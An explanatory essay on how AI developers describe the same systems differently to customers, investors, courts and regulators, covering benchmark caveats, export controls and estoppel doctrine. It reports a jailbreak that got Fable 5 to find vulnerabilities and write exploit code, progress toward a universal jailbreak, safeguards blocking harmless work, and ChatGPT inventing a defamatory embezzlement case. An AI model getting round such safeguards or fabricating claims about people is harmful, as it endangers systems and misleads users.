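# Holding AI developers to consistent claims about what their systems can do

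## Why the same AI system is described differently to different audiences

An AI developer describes the same system to customers, investors, judges in lawsuits, safety and export regulators, government buyers and the public. These audiences make different decisions, so the developer has different reasons to make the system sound stronger or weaker, safer or more dangerous. No single body of law deals with the differences between these descriptions. Anyone who wants to hold a developer to one consistent account has to use rules on advertising, securities, evidence and court procedure, most of them much older than AI, along with a few recent statutes on the most advanced systems.

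Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify the information it gives them and exercise their own professional judgment. Individual users of the ordinary ChatGPT agree, under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), not to treat its answers as a "substitute for professional advice". They also accept the service "as is" and agree that OpenAI will owe them no more than $100 or what they paid for the service over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater.

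When similar wording in OpenAI's usage policies caused a stir in late 2025, Karan Singhal of OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would remain a "great resource" on legal and health questions. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, took this as a sign that the company wants to earn money from people who seek such advice while escaping liability when the advice is bad. That seems right as an account of the incentives. It is less clear that the two messages contradict each other, since a source can be useful most of the time and still not be reliable enough to depend on.

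Microsoft's terms for its assistant Copilot described the product as "for entertainment purposes only", while, as the technology site Android Authority pointed out in April 2026, its advertising showed Copilot working out new strategies for a business. Microsoft then told the press that the wording needed an update, ITPro reported.

### What each audience rewards

Buyers pay for capability. When Anthropic launched two models on June 9, 2026, it told customers that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. This was a capability claim, meaning a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, and how reliably. The other product, Claude Fable 5, ran on the same underlying model, but Anthropic had added classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic's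 description of the classifiers was a safeguard claim, meaning a statement about how a developer tests, contains, monitors or limits a system. People easily confuse the two kinds of claim, but a developer can truthfully call a model very dangerous and a product built on it safe.

Safeguards can put buyers off because they also block harmless work. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, acknowledged this in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) and described the launch settings as deliberately conservative. In its announcement, Anthropic reassured customers that more than 95% of sessions were never handed off to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Three days later, in a dispute with the government, the company cited users' complaints about overly broad safeguards as evidence that the safeguards were strong.

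The developer's incentive reverses after the sale, when it would rather have promised little in case a customer acts on a wrong answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes disclaimers that limit such promises as one way OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability onto users.

Investors also reward capability, and they may reward danger, because a model that could break into a bank's computers is obviously powerful. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some observers suspect that Anthropic stresses the risks of its models partly to persuade the market that it has the most powerful technology. That is a guess about motive, and the warnings may be entirely sincere. Either way, Anthropic has the same financial incentive as any company that wants investors' money.

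In court, a company describes its system in whatever way limits its liability, so the description changes from case to case. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) collects several examples. Two German publishers sued Google after its AI search summaries falsely called them scams. Google argued that its AI merely conveys what other people have written, and that users know not to trust it blindly. It lost, and planned to appeal. Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot character service, was sued over a teenager's suicide and argued that its chatbot's output was free speech, which treats the chatbot as much more like an author than a search engine. Developers sued for training models on copyrighted books have compared that training to the way a person reads, learns and then writes something new.

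Boyd presents this as a dilemma for technology companies, whose chatbots either can be responsible for what they produce or cannot. But the arguments in his examples came from different companies, in different countries and under different laws, and no company reversed itself. The arguments also concern what kind of thing a chatbot is, which is a separate question from how well it performs. The cases do show that defendants describe their technology according to the defense they need.

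Safety regulators ask mainly about dangerous capabilities, those that could contribute to very large harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Developers answer in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California now requires large developers to publish one, which it calls a frontier AI framework. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests, abilities and risks. In these documents, a developer gains by appearing to have tested thoroughly, but also by finding little danger, because a serious finding can oblige it, under its own framework, to add costly precautions or delay the model.

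Government buyers want AI models that are both advanced and controllable. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, President Trump directed the national security agencies to obtain the most advanced models and to make sure that whatever they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A company bidding for that work has a strong incentive to call its model both powerful and obedient. The company would rather tell export officials, who decide whether foreigners may have the model, that it is unexceptional or very well guarded.

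The last audience is the public, whose trust a developer needs to keep its users and its political standing. But investors, officials and opposing lawyers can also read what a company tells the public. Anthropic's launch announcement, for example, put customers' praise, a price list and a warning that without safeguards the model could help people cause serious damage on one public web page. The written record is also growing. Brien, Pao and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Cooley, warned in 2026 that new state laws on AI transparency require developers to speak "to more audiences about the same systems". Plaintiffs and regulators can then compare those compliance records with a company's securities filings, earnings calls and marketing.

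### Why 2026 raised the stakes

Before 2026, the federal government tested new models under agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI had made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but not every leading developer took part. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators.

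In section 3(c) of the order, the president disclaimed any intent to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the Congressional Research Service described the scheme as stopping short of formal licensing. It noted a possible gap if major developers decline to join, and a drawback for those that do, who may face more probing questions about their training data and the results of their own adversarial testing. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders will probably find it hard to compare a model's score with what the developer tells its customers.

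On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The bar covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launch. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

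The episode began when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the level of capability shown was "widely available from other models", and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It then trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

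Within three weeks, Anthropic had described the same technology in several ways. At launch it told customers that models of this class could make cyberattacks substantially easier and cheaper. During the dispute it stressed that the disputed output was ordinary. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, while Fable 5 offers no such unique offensive capability. These statements are consistent because the launch warning concerned the underlying model, the June 12 reply concerned what one jailbreak had drawn out of it, and the later remark about Fable 5 concerned the model with its safeguards on.

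Anthropic's launch disclosure and its June 12 statement still differed in emphasis. At launch, the company disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of blocked abilities. In the June 12 statement, it wrote that no tester had yet found one and warned that somebody probably would in time, but it did not repeat that the institute had made progress. Both accounts were true, but someone who read only the later one would have been somewhat more reassured.

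On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". In early July, the press reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In August, Conner argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step amounts to licensing but that together the steps do, because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. He again called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had still not published its framework by then, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers or who may read it.

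Think tanks on both the left and the right have made this diagnosis. The Center for American Progress is progressive and critical of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary preapproval regime. Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote of a "shadow AI policy" made case by case without clear rules. The evidence for calling this a system is thin, since it consists of one formal order and one request that OpenAI chose to grant. Still, "licensing in practice" seems an accurate enough description of what a developer must now expect before a launch.

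Developers have conflicting incentives when they describe a model's capabilities. Under the June order, a high score on a test of hacking ability can bring a model into a federal review and delay its release, but the same score helps sell the model and the company's shares. Claims about safeguards also carry more weight, because Fable 5 was taken off the market over a reported safeguard failure rather than a new finding about its raw capability. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Whether a model does so is a capability claim, and launch announcements usually advertise that kind of advance first.

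### What the law asks of a statement

The law does not generally require a company to describe an AI system the same way to every audience. A company may stress speed to its customers and caution to its regulators. Liability depends on particular statements made to particular people.

A statement is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of a reasonable investor, buyer or official who receives it. The same fact can be material to one of them and trivial to another. For example, a model's ability to write computer viruses may be an export official's main concern but may not matter to a hospital buying a note-taking assistant built on that model.

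Puffery is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, and the law does not punish it as false. Anthropic's remark that its models could do "profound good for the world" is probably puffery. Its claim to have the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model would be harder to excuse as puffery, because it could be tested.

Some kinds of fraud claim require scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. An executive who has read the correct test score and repeats a wrong one very likely has scienter, while a salesperson who passes on the wrong score in good faith does not.

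A company can make opposite statements about the same model and go unpunished if both were vague or if neither mattered to the people who heard it. Consistency doesn't rule out fraud, because a statement that matches everything else the company has said can still be fraudulent if it is false and material and the speaker knew it was false.

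## When two statements about a capability conflict

Two statements about an AI system contradict each other only if they cannot both be true. A developer accused of contradicting itself will usually answer that it was talking about two different things, and often it will be right, as Anthropic was in June when it described its technology as both dangerous and ordinary. So before using any of the legal tools, a plaintiff or regulator has to check whether the statements concern the same version of the model, the same attached safeguards and tools, and the same task, test conditions, threshold for success, and date. If they do and still cannot both be true, they contradict each other.

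### The six points

Most of the six appear in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 post launching its new model. In a footnote, OpenAI explained that its comparisons used the version of the older GPT-5.6 Sol that it offers to programmers and in its work products, which differs slightly from the version in ordinary ChatGPT chats. Differences between versions can matter more than that. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of reasoning tests, reported a score of 75.7% for OpenAI's o3 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

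OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability without the safeguards it puts on the commercial product, and the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write even a demonstration attack. So an engineer who says GPT-6 Astra can write attacks and a salesperson who says it won't are both telling the truth.

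A test's task can change while its name stays almost the same. OpenAI was concerned that ExploitBench's older flaws might have appeared in GPT-6 Astra's training data, so it built a second set using flaws from June to August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on that second set.

Test conditions include elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and extra training. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have been tested hard enough. This makes it much harder to prove that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, and a developer could test weakly on purpose.

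On SRE-Bench, in which models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. A customer who won't check the answers should care about the lower figure, but a security official should probably care about the higher one, because an attacker can often try again.

Dates matter partly because developers revise what they publish. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Anyone comparing two statements therefore needs dated copies of both. OpenAI told Fortune that most test results have a few percentage points of noise, so a small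 gap between two figures may mean nothing.

### A worked example: 100% and 70.3%

In March 2026, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, a test that gives models simple puzzle games whose rules and goal they have to work out by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but with an adapter suited to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%.

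The two setups use different harnesses, the software that controls a model's tools and memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize defended using both in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, written about the September model. It uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to see how well a model performs with the memory features its maker designed for it. It promised to publish both results, clearly labeled.

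OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had been losing its reasoning after every move. Turning on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI therefore blamed the low score on elicitation, meaning how testers had run the model.

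François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He recognized that this could make comparisons between companies uneven, but would accept that "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

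ARC-AGI-3 scores are also easy to misread because they reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people, not just the share of games it solves. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The table below applies this to sentences that a developer, a rival or a journalist might write. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads by leaving something out. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's competing model, scored 81.2% on the standard setup.

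| Statement about GPT-6.2 Astra | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "It scored 100% with OpenAI's adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup." | True | The speaker gives the conditions with each figure. |
| "It scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3." | Half-truth, if the audience is comparing models | The omitted setup accounts for almost 30 points. |
| "It scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3." | Half-truth, if the audience wants to know the most it can do | The speaker leaves out the better result. |
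| "It scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%." | Half-truth | The figures come from different setups. On the standard one, Fable 5.2 is 10.9 points ahead. |
| "It has the top score on the standard setup." | False | Fable 5.2 scored higher. |
| "It cannot score above 70.3%." | False | It scored 100% with the adapter. |
| "It failed 30% of the games on the standard setup." | Unsupported | The score measures efficiency as well as success. |

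The "100%" given without its settings is the hardest of these to judge. It appeared in the headline of a Brazilian news item, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). A programmer who will run the model with the same settings loses very little by not hearing about them, but an investor who takes the figure as proof of a lead over Anthropic is misled. The "70.3%" given alone would lead an export official to underestimate the model, because the official needs to know what it can do when someone sets it up well.

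### "Can do" and "can be relied on to do"

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures them by their time horizon. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length, and find the length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks.

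A developer with that result could truthfully tell investors that its model can do software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It could also truthfully warn customers not to rely on the model for such tasks, because it fails about half of them.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had a horizon of 14 and a half hours at 50% success but only about an hour at 80%. METR fits its results with a logistic curve in which a model with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The two estimates imply a β of about 0.53. Extended to 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of roughly nine seconds.

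The nine-second figure is too uncertain to quote as a measurement, because it lies far from the part of the curve that METR can estimate well, and a few faulty tasks could move it a lot. Still, it shows how little anyone can infer about near-certain success from a 50% figure.

A model with a 50% overall success rate might succeed every time on half the tasks and never on the rest, rather than half the time on each. A customer whose work resembles the first half could find it very dependable, but would have to test it on that work to know.

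People who quote time horizons also often apply them to work beyond the kinds of tasks measured. METR's tasks largely involve software, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks have also changed over time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, which is too short for the newest models. Someone who compares a horizon from early 2026 with one from November may therefore be comparing different tasks as well as different models.

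### Contradiction, scope, change and misleading combinations

Real contradictions are less common than they seem. ARC Prize's published table gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard setup, but TNW noticed that Chollet gave 66% in a post. The model, test and setup were the same, so one of the figures is presumably wrong. This was most likely a slip, and it is hard to see who gained from it. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one or whether the speaker knew.

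More often the two statements differ in scope, like the engineer's and the salesperson's accounts of GPT-6 Astra. Such statements can both be true, but this defends the developer only to the extent that the audience could tell what each one covered. A buyer who hears that "the model" refuses to write attacks may not realize that the refusal depends on safeguards that someone could remove or get around.

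A developer's statement can be true when made and later go out of date. At launch, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra would refuse to write demonstration attacks. In the same passage, it announced plans to loosen the safeguards within weeks, through a program called Daybreak, so that people defending computer systems could do more. The earlier statement will stop being true for any customer who gets the looser version, but that won't make it a lie. Judging such a case depends on what the developer knew when it made the statement, and whether it left the statement up after learning that it was no longer true.

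In the remaining case, both statements are true but together they give a false impression, which makes this case the most useful to a developer that wants to mislead without lying. In its September launch post, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 99.9% came from OpenAI's own harness, but the 7.8% came from the standard one. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol. Opus 5 can also do better than 30.2%, since according to TNW it cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

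OpenAI has a fair defense, since it disclosed in a footnote that it had run GPT-6 Astra on its own harness with two changed settings. TNW accepted that the company was hiding nothing. But the footnote did not include the 62.7%, and OpenAI could have used a closer comparison, the 38.3% it had published for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, although that score came from the public games. Many readers never saw the footnote. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% without the caveat.

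### Scope mismatch and terminology mismatch

Companies can also make conflicting statements unintentionally, because different departments write them. The Cooley article *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes two ways this happens.

A scope mismatch arises because lawyers draft compliance documents narrowly while executives talk broadly. In the article's example, a developer's transparency report describes an incident-reporting procedure for serious failures that covers only one model family. The chief executive later tells investors that the company has robust reporting of any significant incident across all the AI systems that customers have built on that family. Those systems might include a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's note-taker, and the developer may never hear when one fails.

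The executive's claim was about a safeguard, but a capability claim can go wrong in the same way, as when a company tests one model for dangerous abilities and then says it tests "every" model. Pao and colleagues advise companies to search their investor statements for words such as "all", "every", "global" and "fully", which can turn a general reassurance into something a court can check. The narrower document is a good reason to question the executive's claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. The company might have a wider reporting system that it left out of the document because no law required it to describe one. A plaintiff would have to show that no such system existed.

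A terminology mismatch arises when a company uses a term in one sense and a statute or industry standard defines it in another. The AI industry has no common definitions, and the new state laws use different terms from one another. For instance, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, a finding about what the model can do. New York's law uses "critical" for safety incidents, which are things that have gone wrong. An executive who told investors that the company had "no critical cybersecurity issues" might mean there had been no incidents, but a reader who knew the framework could think the executive was denying the company's own finding. Pao and colleagues recommend that companies use the same vocabulary for all audiences.

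### Whether capability is too vague for courts

All of this assumes that a court can tell what a capability claim means, and there are serious reasons to doubt that. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to define what it means for an AI product to work and found problems with every definition. They considered fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. A product could also meet the seller's claims without solving the buyer's problem, because the seller may have promised too little. And if a product has to meet everyone's expectations to work, nearly every ethical complaint about AI counts as a failure to work.

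A court only needs to know what one company claimed on one occasion, not what capability means in general. Raji and colleagues note that performance claims are often easier to measure than other complaints about AI. Courts can also use a technical definition that a company has adopted. When investors sued over the robotaxi company Cruise, the court treated "Level 4" autonomy, an engineering term, as a claim it could test. Similarly, a developer that advertises an ARC-AGI-3 score invites comparison with ARC Prize's published rules.

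Comparing two statements works for a score and much less well for the ability behind it. A court could not conclude that a model is twice as capable because it scores twice as high. OpenAI's September post opened by calling GPT-6 Astra "the world’s most intelligent and aligned model". Further down, it listed results from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. A court would probably dismiss "most intelligent" as puffery, since intelligence has no agreed measure. If OpenAI had written "most intelligent on the Artificial Analysis index", its own table would have shown the claim to be false.

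Companies have noticed that precise claims expose them to legal risk. Pao and colleagues advise that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a definition. A shared measure of capability would make that advice harder to follow, but developers have not agreed on one.

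## Estoppel: being held to a position taken before a court or regulator

When two statements about a model conflict, the most direct response is to stop the developer from making the second. Estoppel is a family of rules that prevent a party from asserting something because of what it said or did before. The applicable rule depends mainly on who heard the first statement. Judicial estoppel covers statements to a court, regulatory estoppel covers statements to a regulator, and equitable estoppel protects anyone who relied on a statement and was harmed as a result.

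### Judicial estoppel

The leading American case is *New Hampshire v. Maine*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2001. The two states disputed their border along the Piscataqua River, which King George II had placed in 1740 at the "Middle of the River". During an earlier dispute over lobster fishing, New Hampshire had agreed with Maine that those words meant the middle of the main navigation channel, and in 1977 the Court entered a judgment on that basis. In 2000 New Hampshire sued again, arguing that the border ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the whole river, the harbor and a naval shipyard. The Court dismissed the suit without deciding which state was right about the history.

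Justice Ginsburg weighed three factors in her opinion. The first is whether the later position is clearly inconsistent with the earlier one. It was, because New Hampshire had first placed the boundary in the middle of the river and later placed it at the bank. The second is whether the party persuaded a court to accept the earlier position, as New Hampshire had. The third is whether the party would gain an unfair advantage, or unfairly harm its opponent, if the court let it switch. New Hampshire had settled the first case on terms it liked and now wanted to take more from Maine. The Court declined to turn these factors into fixed requirements, so judges can consider other circumstances.

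Because of the second factor, advertising alone cannot trigger judicial estoppel, since no court has accepted the advertised claim. The Court reasoned that if a party never won with its earlier position, there is no risk of inconsistent court decisions, and so little threat to the integrity of the courts. Microsoft could advertise Copilot as a business strategist and then tell a judge that it is only for entertainment, and judicial estoppel would not apply. Statements in system cards, safety frameworks and earnings calls do not trigger it on their own either.

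A losing argument doesn't bind the party that made it either, and a private settlement usually leaves no position that a court has accepted. New Hampshire had also settled, but the Court had approved that settlement and the reading of the 1740 decree that came with it. Avoiding estoppel is therefore one more reason for AI developers to settle privately. Meta, for example, settled a defamation suit over its chatbot in August 2025, four months after the activist Robby Starbuck filed it, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

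New Hampshire also argued that it would never have agreed to the 1977 judgment had it known the history better. The Court accepted that estoppel may be wrong where the earlier position came from inadvertence or mistake. But it rejected the argument because the old documents had been just as available in the 1970s, and New Hampshire had had every reason to read them. A developer might make a similar argument if it had told a court that its model lacked some ability and better elicitation later revealed it. By the Court's reasoning, the argument would be fairly strong if nobody had known how to elicit the ability at the time, but weak if the developer had not bothered to try.

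The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the issue of mistakes in June 2026, in *Keathley v. Buddy Ayers Construction, Inc.* A man in bankruptcy had sued over a car accident without telling the bankruptcy court about his claim. The lower courts threw out his suit because he knew the facts and might have had a motive to hide them. The justices unanimously found this test too rigid and told courts to look at all the circumstances. A developer accused of switching positions can therefore offer any evidence that its first statement was an honest error.

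The doctrine may not last in its present form. Every federal court of appeals recognizes some version of it, but Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote in *Keathley* that its foundation is questionable and that the Supreme Court has apparently enforced it only once, in a second lawsuit between the same two states. In August, Judge Don Willett of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, concurring in *In the Matter of Sourcewater, Incorporated* (Smith, 2026), looked for a source of judicial estoppel in equity, the inherent powers of courts and the common law. He found support for, at most, a narrow core resembling the river case, in which the same opponent had relied on the earlier position. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, the doctrine would be almost useless against AI developers, because the person suing a developer today was rarely involved in its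 earlier cases.

### Equitable estoppel

Equitable estoppel is much older, and Willett cites English examples from the 1680s. The person invoking it must show that the other party made a representation to them, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they would be harmed if the other party went back on it. A court need not have accepted the representation, so one made in an advertisement or a sales call can be enough.

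Suppose a developer's sales staff tell a hospital that a model can safely summarize patient records without a doctor checking each summary. The hospital then cuts the staff who check summaries. When a patient is injured because of a bad summary and the hospital seeks compensation, the developer replies that everyone knows such models need checking. The hospital could try to stop the developer from making that argument. Another hospital that only read about the sales call could not, because the developer made no claim to it.

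Most customers would also fail to prove reliance. OpenAI's terms for its healthcare product include an instruction to always verify its output, and a customer who agreed to that will struggle to show that relying on an unchecked answer was reasonable. The hospital's best argument would be that the salesperson's promise was more specific than the contract and came later, though many business contracts also exclude anything outside the written agreement.

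### Arguing both ways in one case

A party has wide freedom to contradict itself within a single lawsuit. Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party state as many separate claims or defenses as it has, "regardless of consistency". A developer could plead that its chatbot never gave a user dangerous instructions, that the instructions would not have worked if it had, and that the user ignored a warning.

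Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses because nobody knows at the start of a case what the evidence will show. A defendant who had to choose one defense then would sometimes guess wrong and lose a sound one. Lawyers must still have a proper basis for each argument, so the rule doesn't permit a defense that the developer knows to be false. Once a court has accepted one of the alternatives, judicial estoppel may prevent the developer from winning a later case with another.

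Anyone who finds an awkward statement in a developer's court papers should therefore check whether it was a defense pleaded in the alternative, which commits the developer to very little, or a position that won the case, which may commit it to a good deal.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Fred Riehl, a journalist, sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. On May 3, 2023, he used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and supplied only a link. ChatGPT first answered that it could not access the internet. When Riehl entered the link again, it produced a summary of an embezzlement case that did not exist. After another try, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's.

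Riehl suspected a mistake at once, confirmed it within about 90 minutes, and never published the story. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI asked the court to end the case without a trial. It argued that no reasonable person in Riehl's position could have taken the output as a factual statement about Walters. OpenAI's terms of use warned of incorrect output, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional" answers before. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters replied that the company was "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a story while admitting it may be untrue.

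On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. One was that the output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact and because Riehl himself had not believed it.

The judge's second ground was that Walters could not show fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company had made extensive efforts to reduce such errors.

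Finally, Walters could not recover damages, because he had admitted under oath that the episode did him no harm and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The disclaimers helped OpenAI by making it less reasonable to believe the output and by serving as evidence that the company had taken care. But the court also relied on Riehl's past experience, ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, and the fact that ChatGPT's information stopped before the lawsuit existed. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman observed that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, suing over chatbot errors has no future. The law firm Haynes Boone was more cautious, noting that this was one trial court's ruling on unusual facts, and that a case in which a reader believed the output or repeated it to others would raise different questions.

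### Could the ruling stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT reliable?

Suppose customers sue OpenAI for advertising ChatGPT as reliable, and OpenAI argues that the advertisements are true. The customers ask the judge to bar that defense because OpenAI won the Walters case by stressing how unreliable ChatGPT is.

They would probably fail at the first factor, clear inconsistency. OpenAI's argument in Georgia was about one exchange with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model with no internet connection and little knowledge of events after 2021. OpenAI never told the court that ChatGPT was usually wrong, and a product that is right nearly all the time can still need a warning. OpenAI's brief included an expert's remark that the company's models "continually top various benchmarks", and the same expert explained that a language model can summarize a document the user supplies, as ChatGPT had done in Riehl's first chat.

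The customers would have a stronger argument if they relied on a broader statement. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI suggested while defending the case that ChatGPT's outputs can never really count as facts, because they are "probabilistic". That would be much harder to reconcile with an advertisement for reliable answers. OpenAI also said in the brief that no developer could feasibly monitor the factual accuracy of a model's output as it appears. If OpenAI ever told a court that it checks each answer before the user sees it, an opponent could point to a real conflict.

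The customers have some support on the second factor, acceptance, because Gibson Dunn, the firm that defended OpenAI, announced that the judge had adopted "all our arguments". But the passages that Goldman quotes from the ruling are limited to "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew about made-up answers and had read the warnings. The judge had also denied OpenAI's earlier motion to dismiss without giving reasons, so OpenAI did not win on anything it argued only in that motion. And OpenAI would have won on fault or damages even if the disclaimers had failed, so it is harder to say that it won because of them.

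The customers' strongest factor is unfair advantage. OpenAI would have defeated one plaintiff by pointing to its product's weakness and the next by pointing to its strength, which most people would find unattractive. But the customers lost nothing through the Georgia ruling, and Walters, by his own account, had suffered no harm that OpenAI avoided paying for.

Even if all three factors were closer to being met, the passage of time would be a serious obstacle. In the river case, the Court remarked that only New Hampshire's interpretation of the historical evidence had changed since 1976. By contrast, OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with several generations of models, and ChatGPT can now search the web. A claim about ChatGPT's reliability in 2026 concerns a different system, and the company could truthfully make it without contradicting its brief.

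Statements about language models in general are a partial exception. OpenAI's expert said that all the major models then available could make things up because of their "generative nature". A reason of that kind still applies after a new model is released, but the expert limited it to those models, and OpenAI would say that error rates have fallen considerably since.

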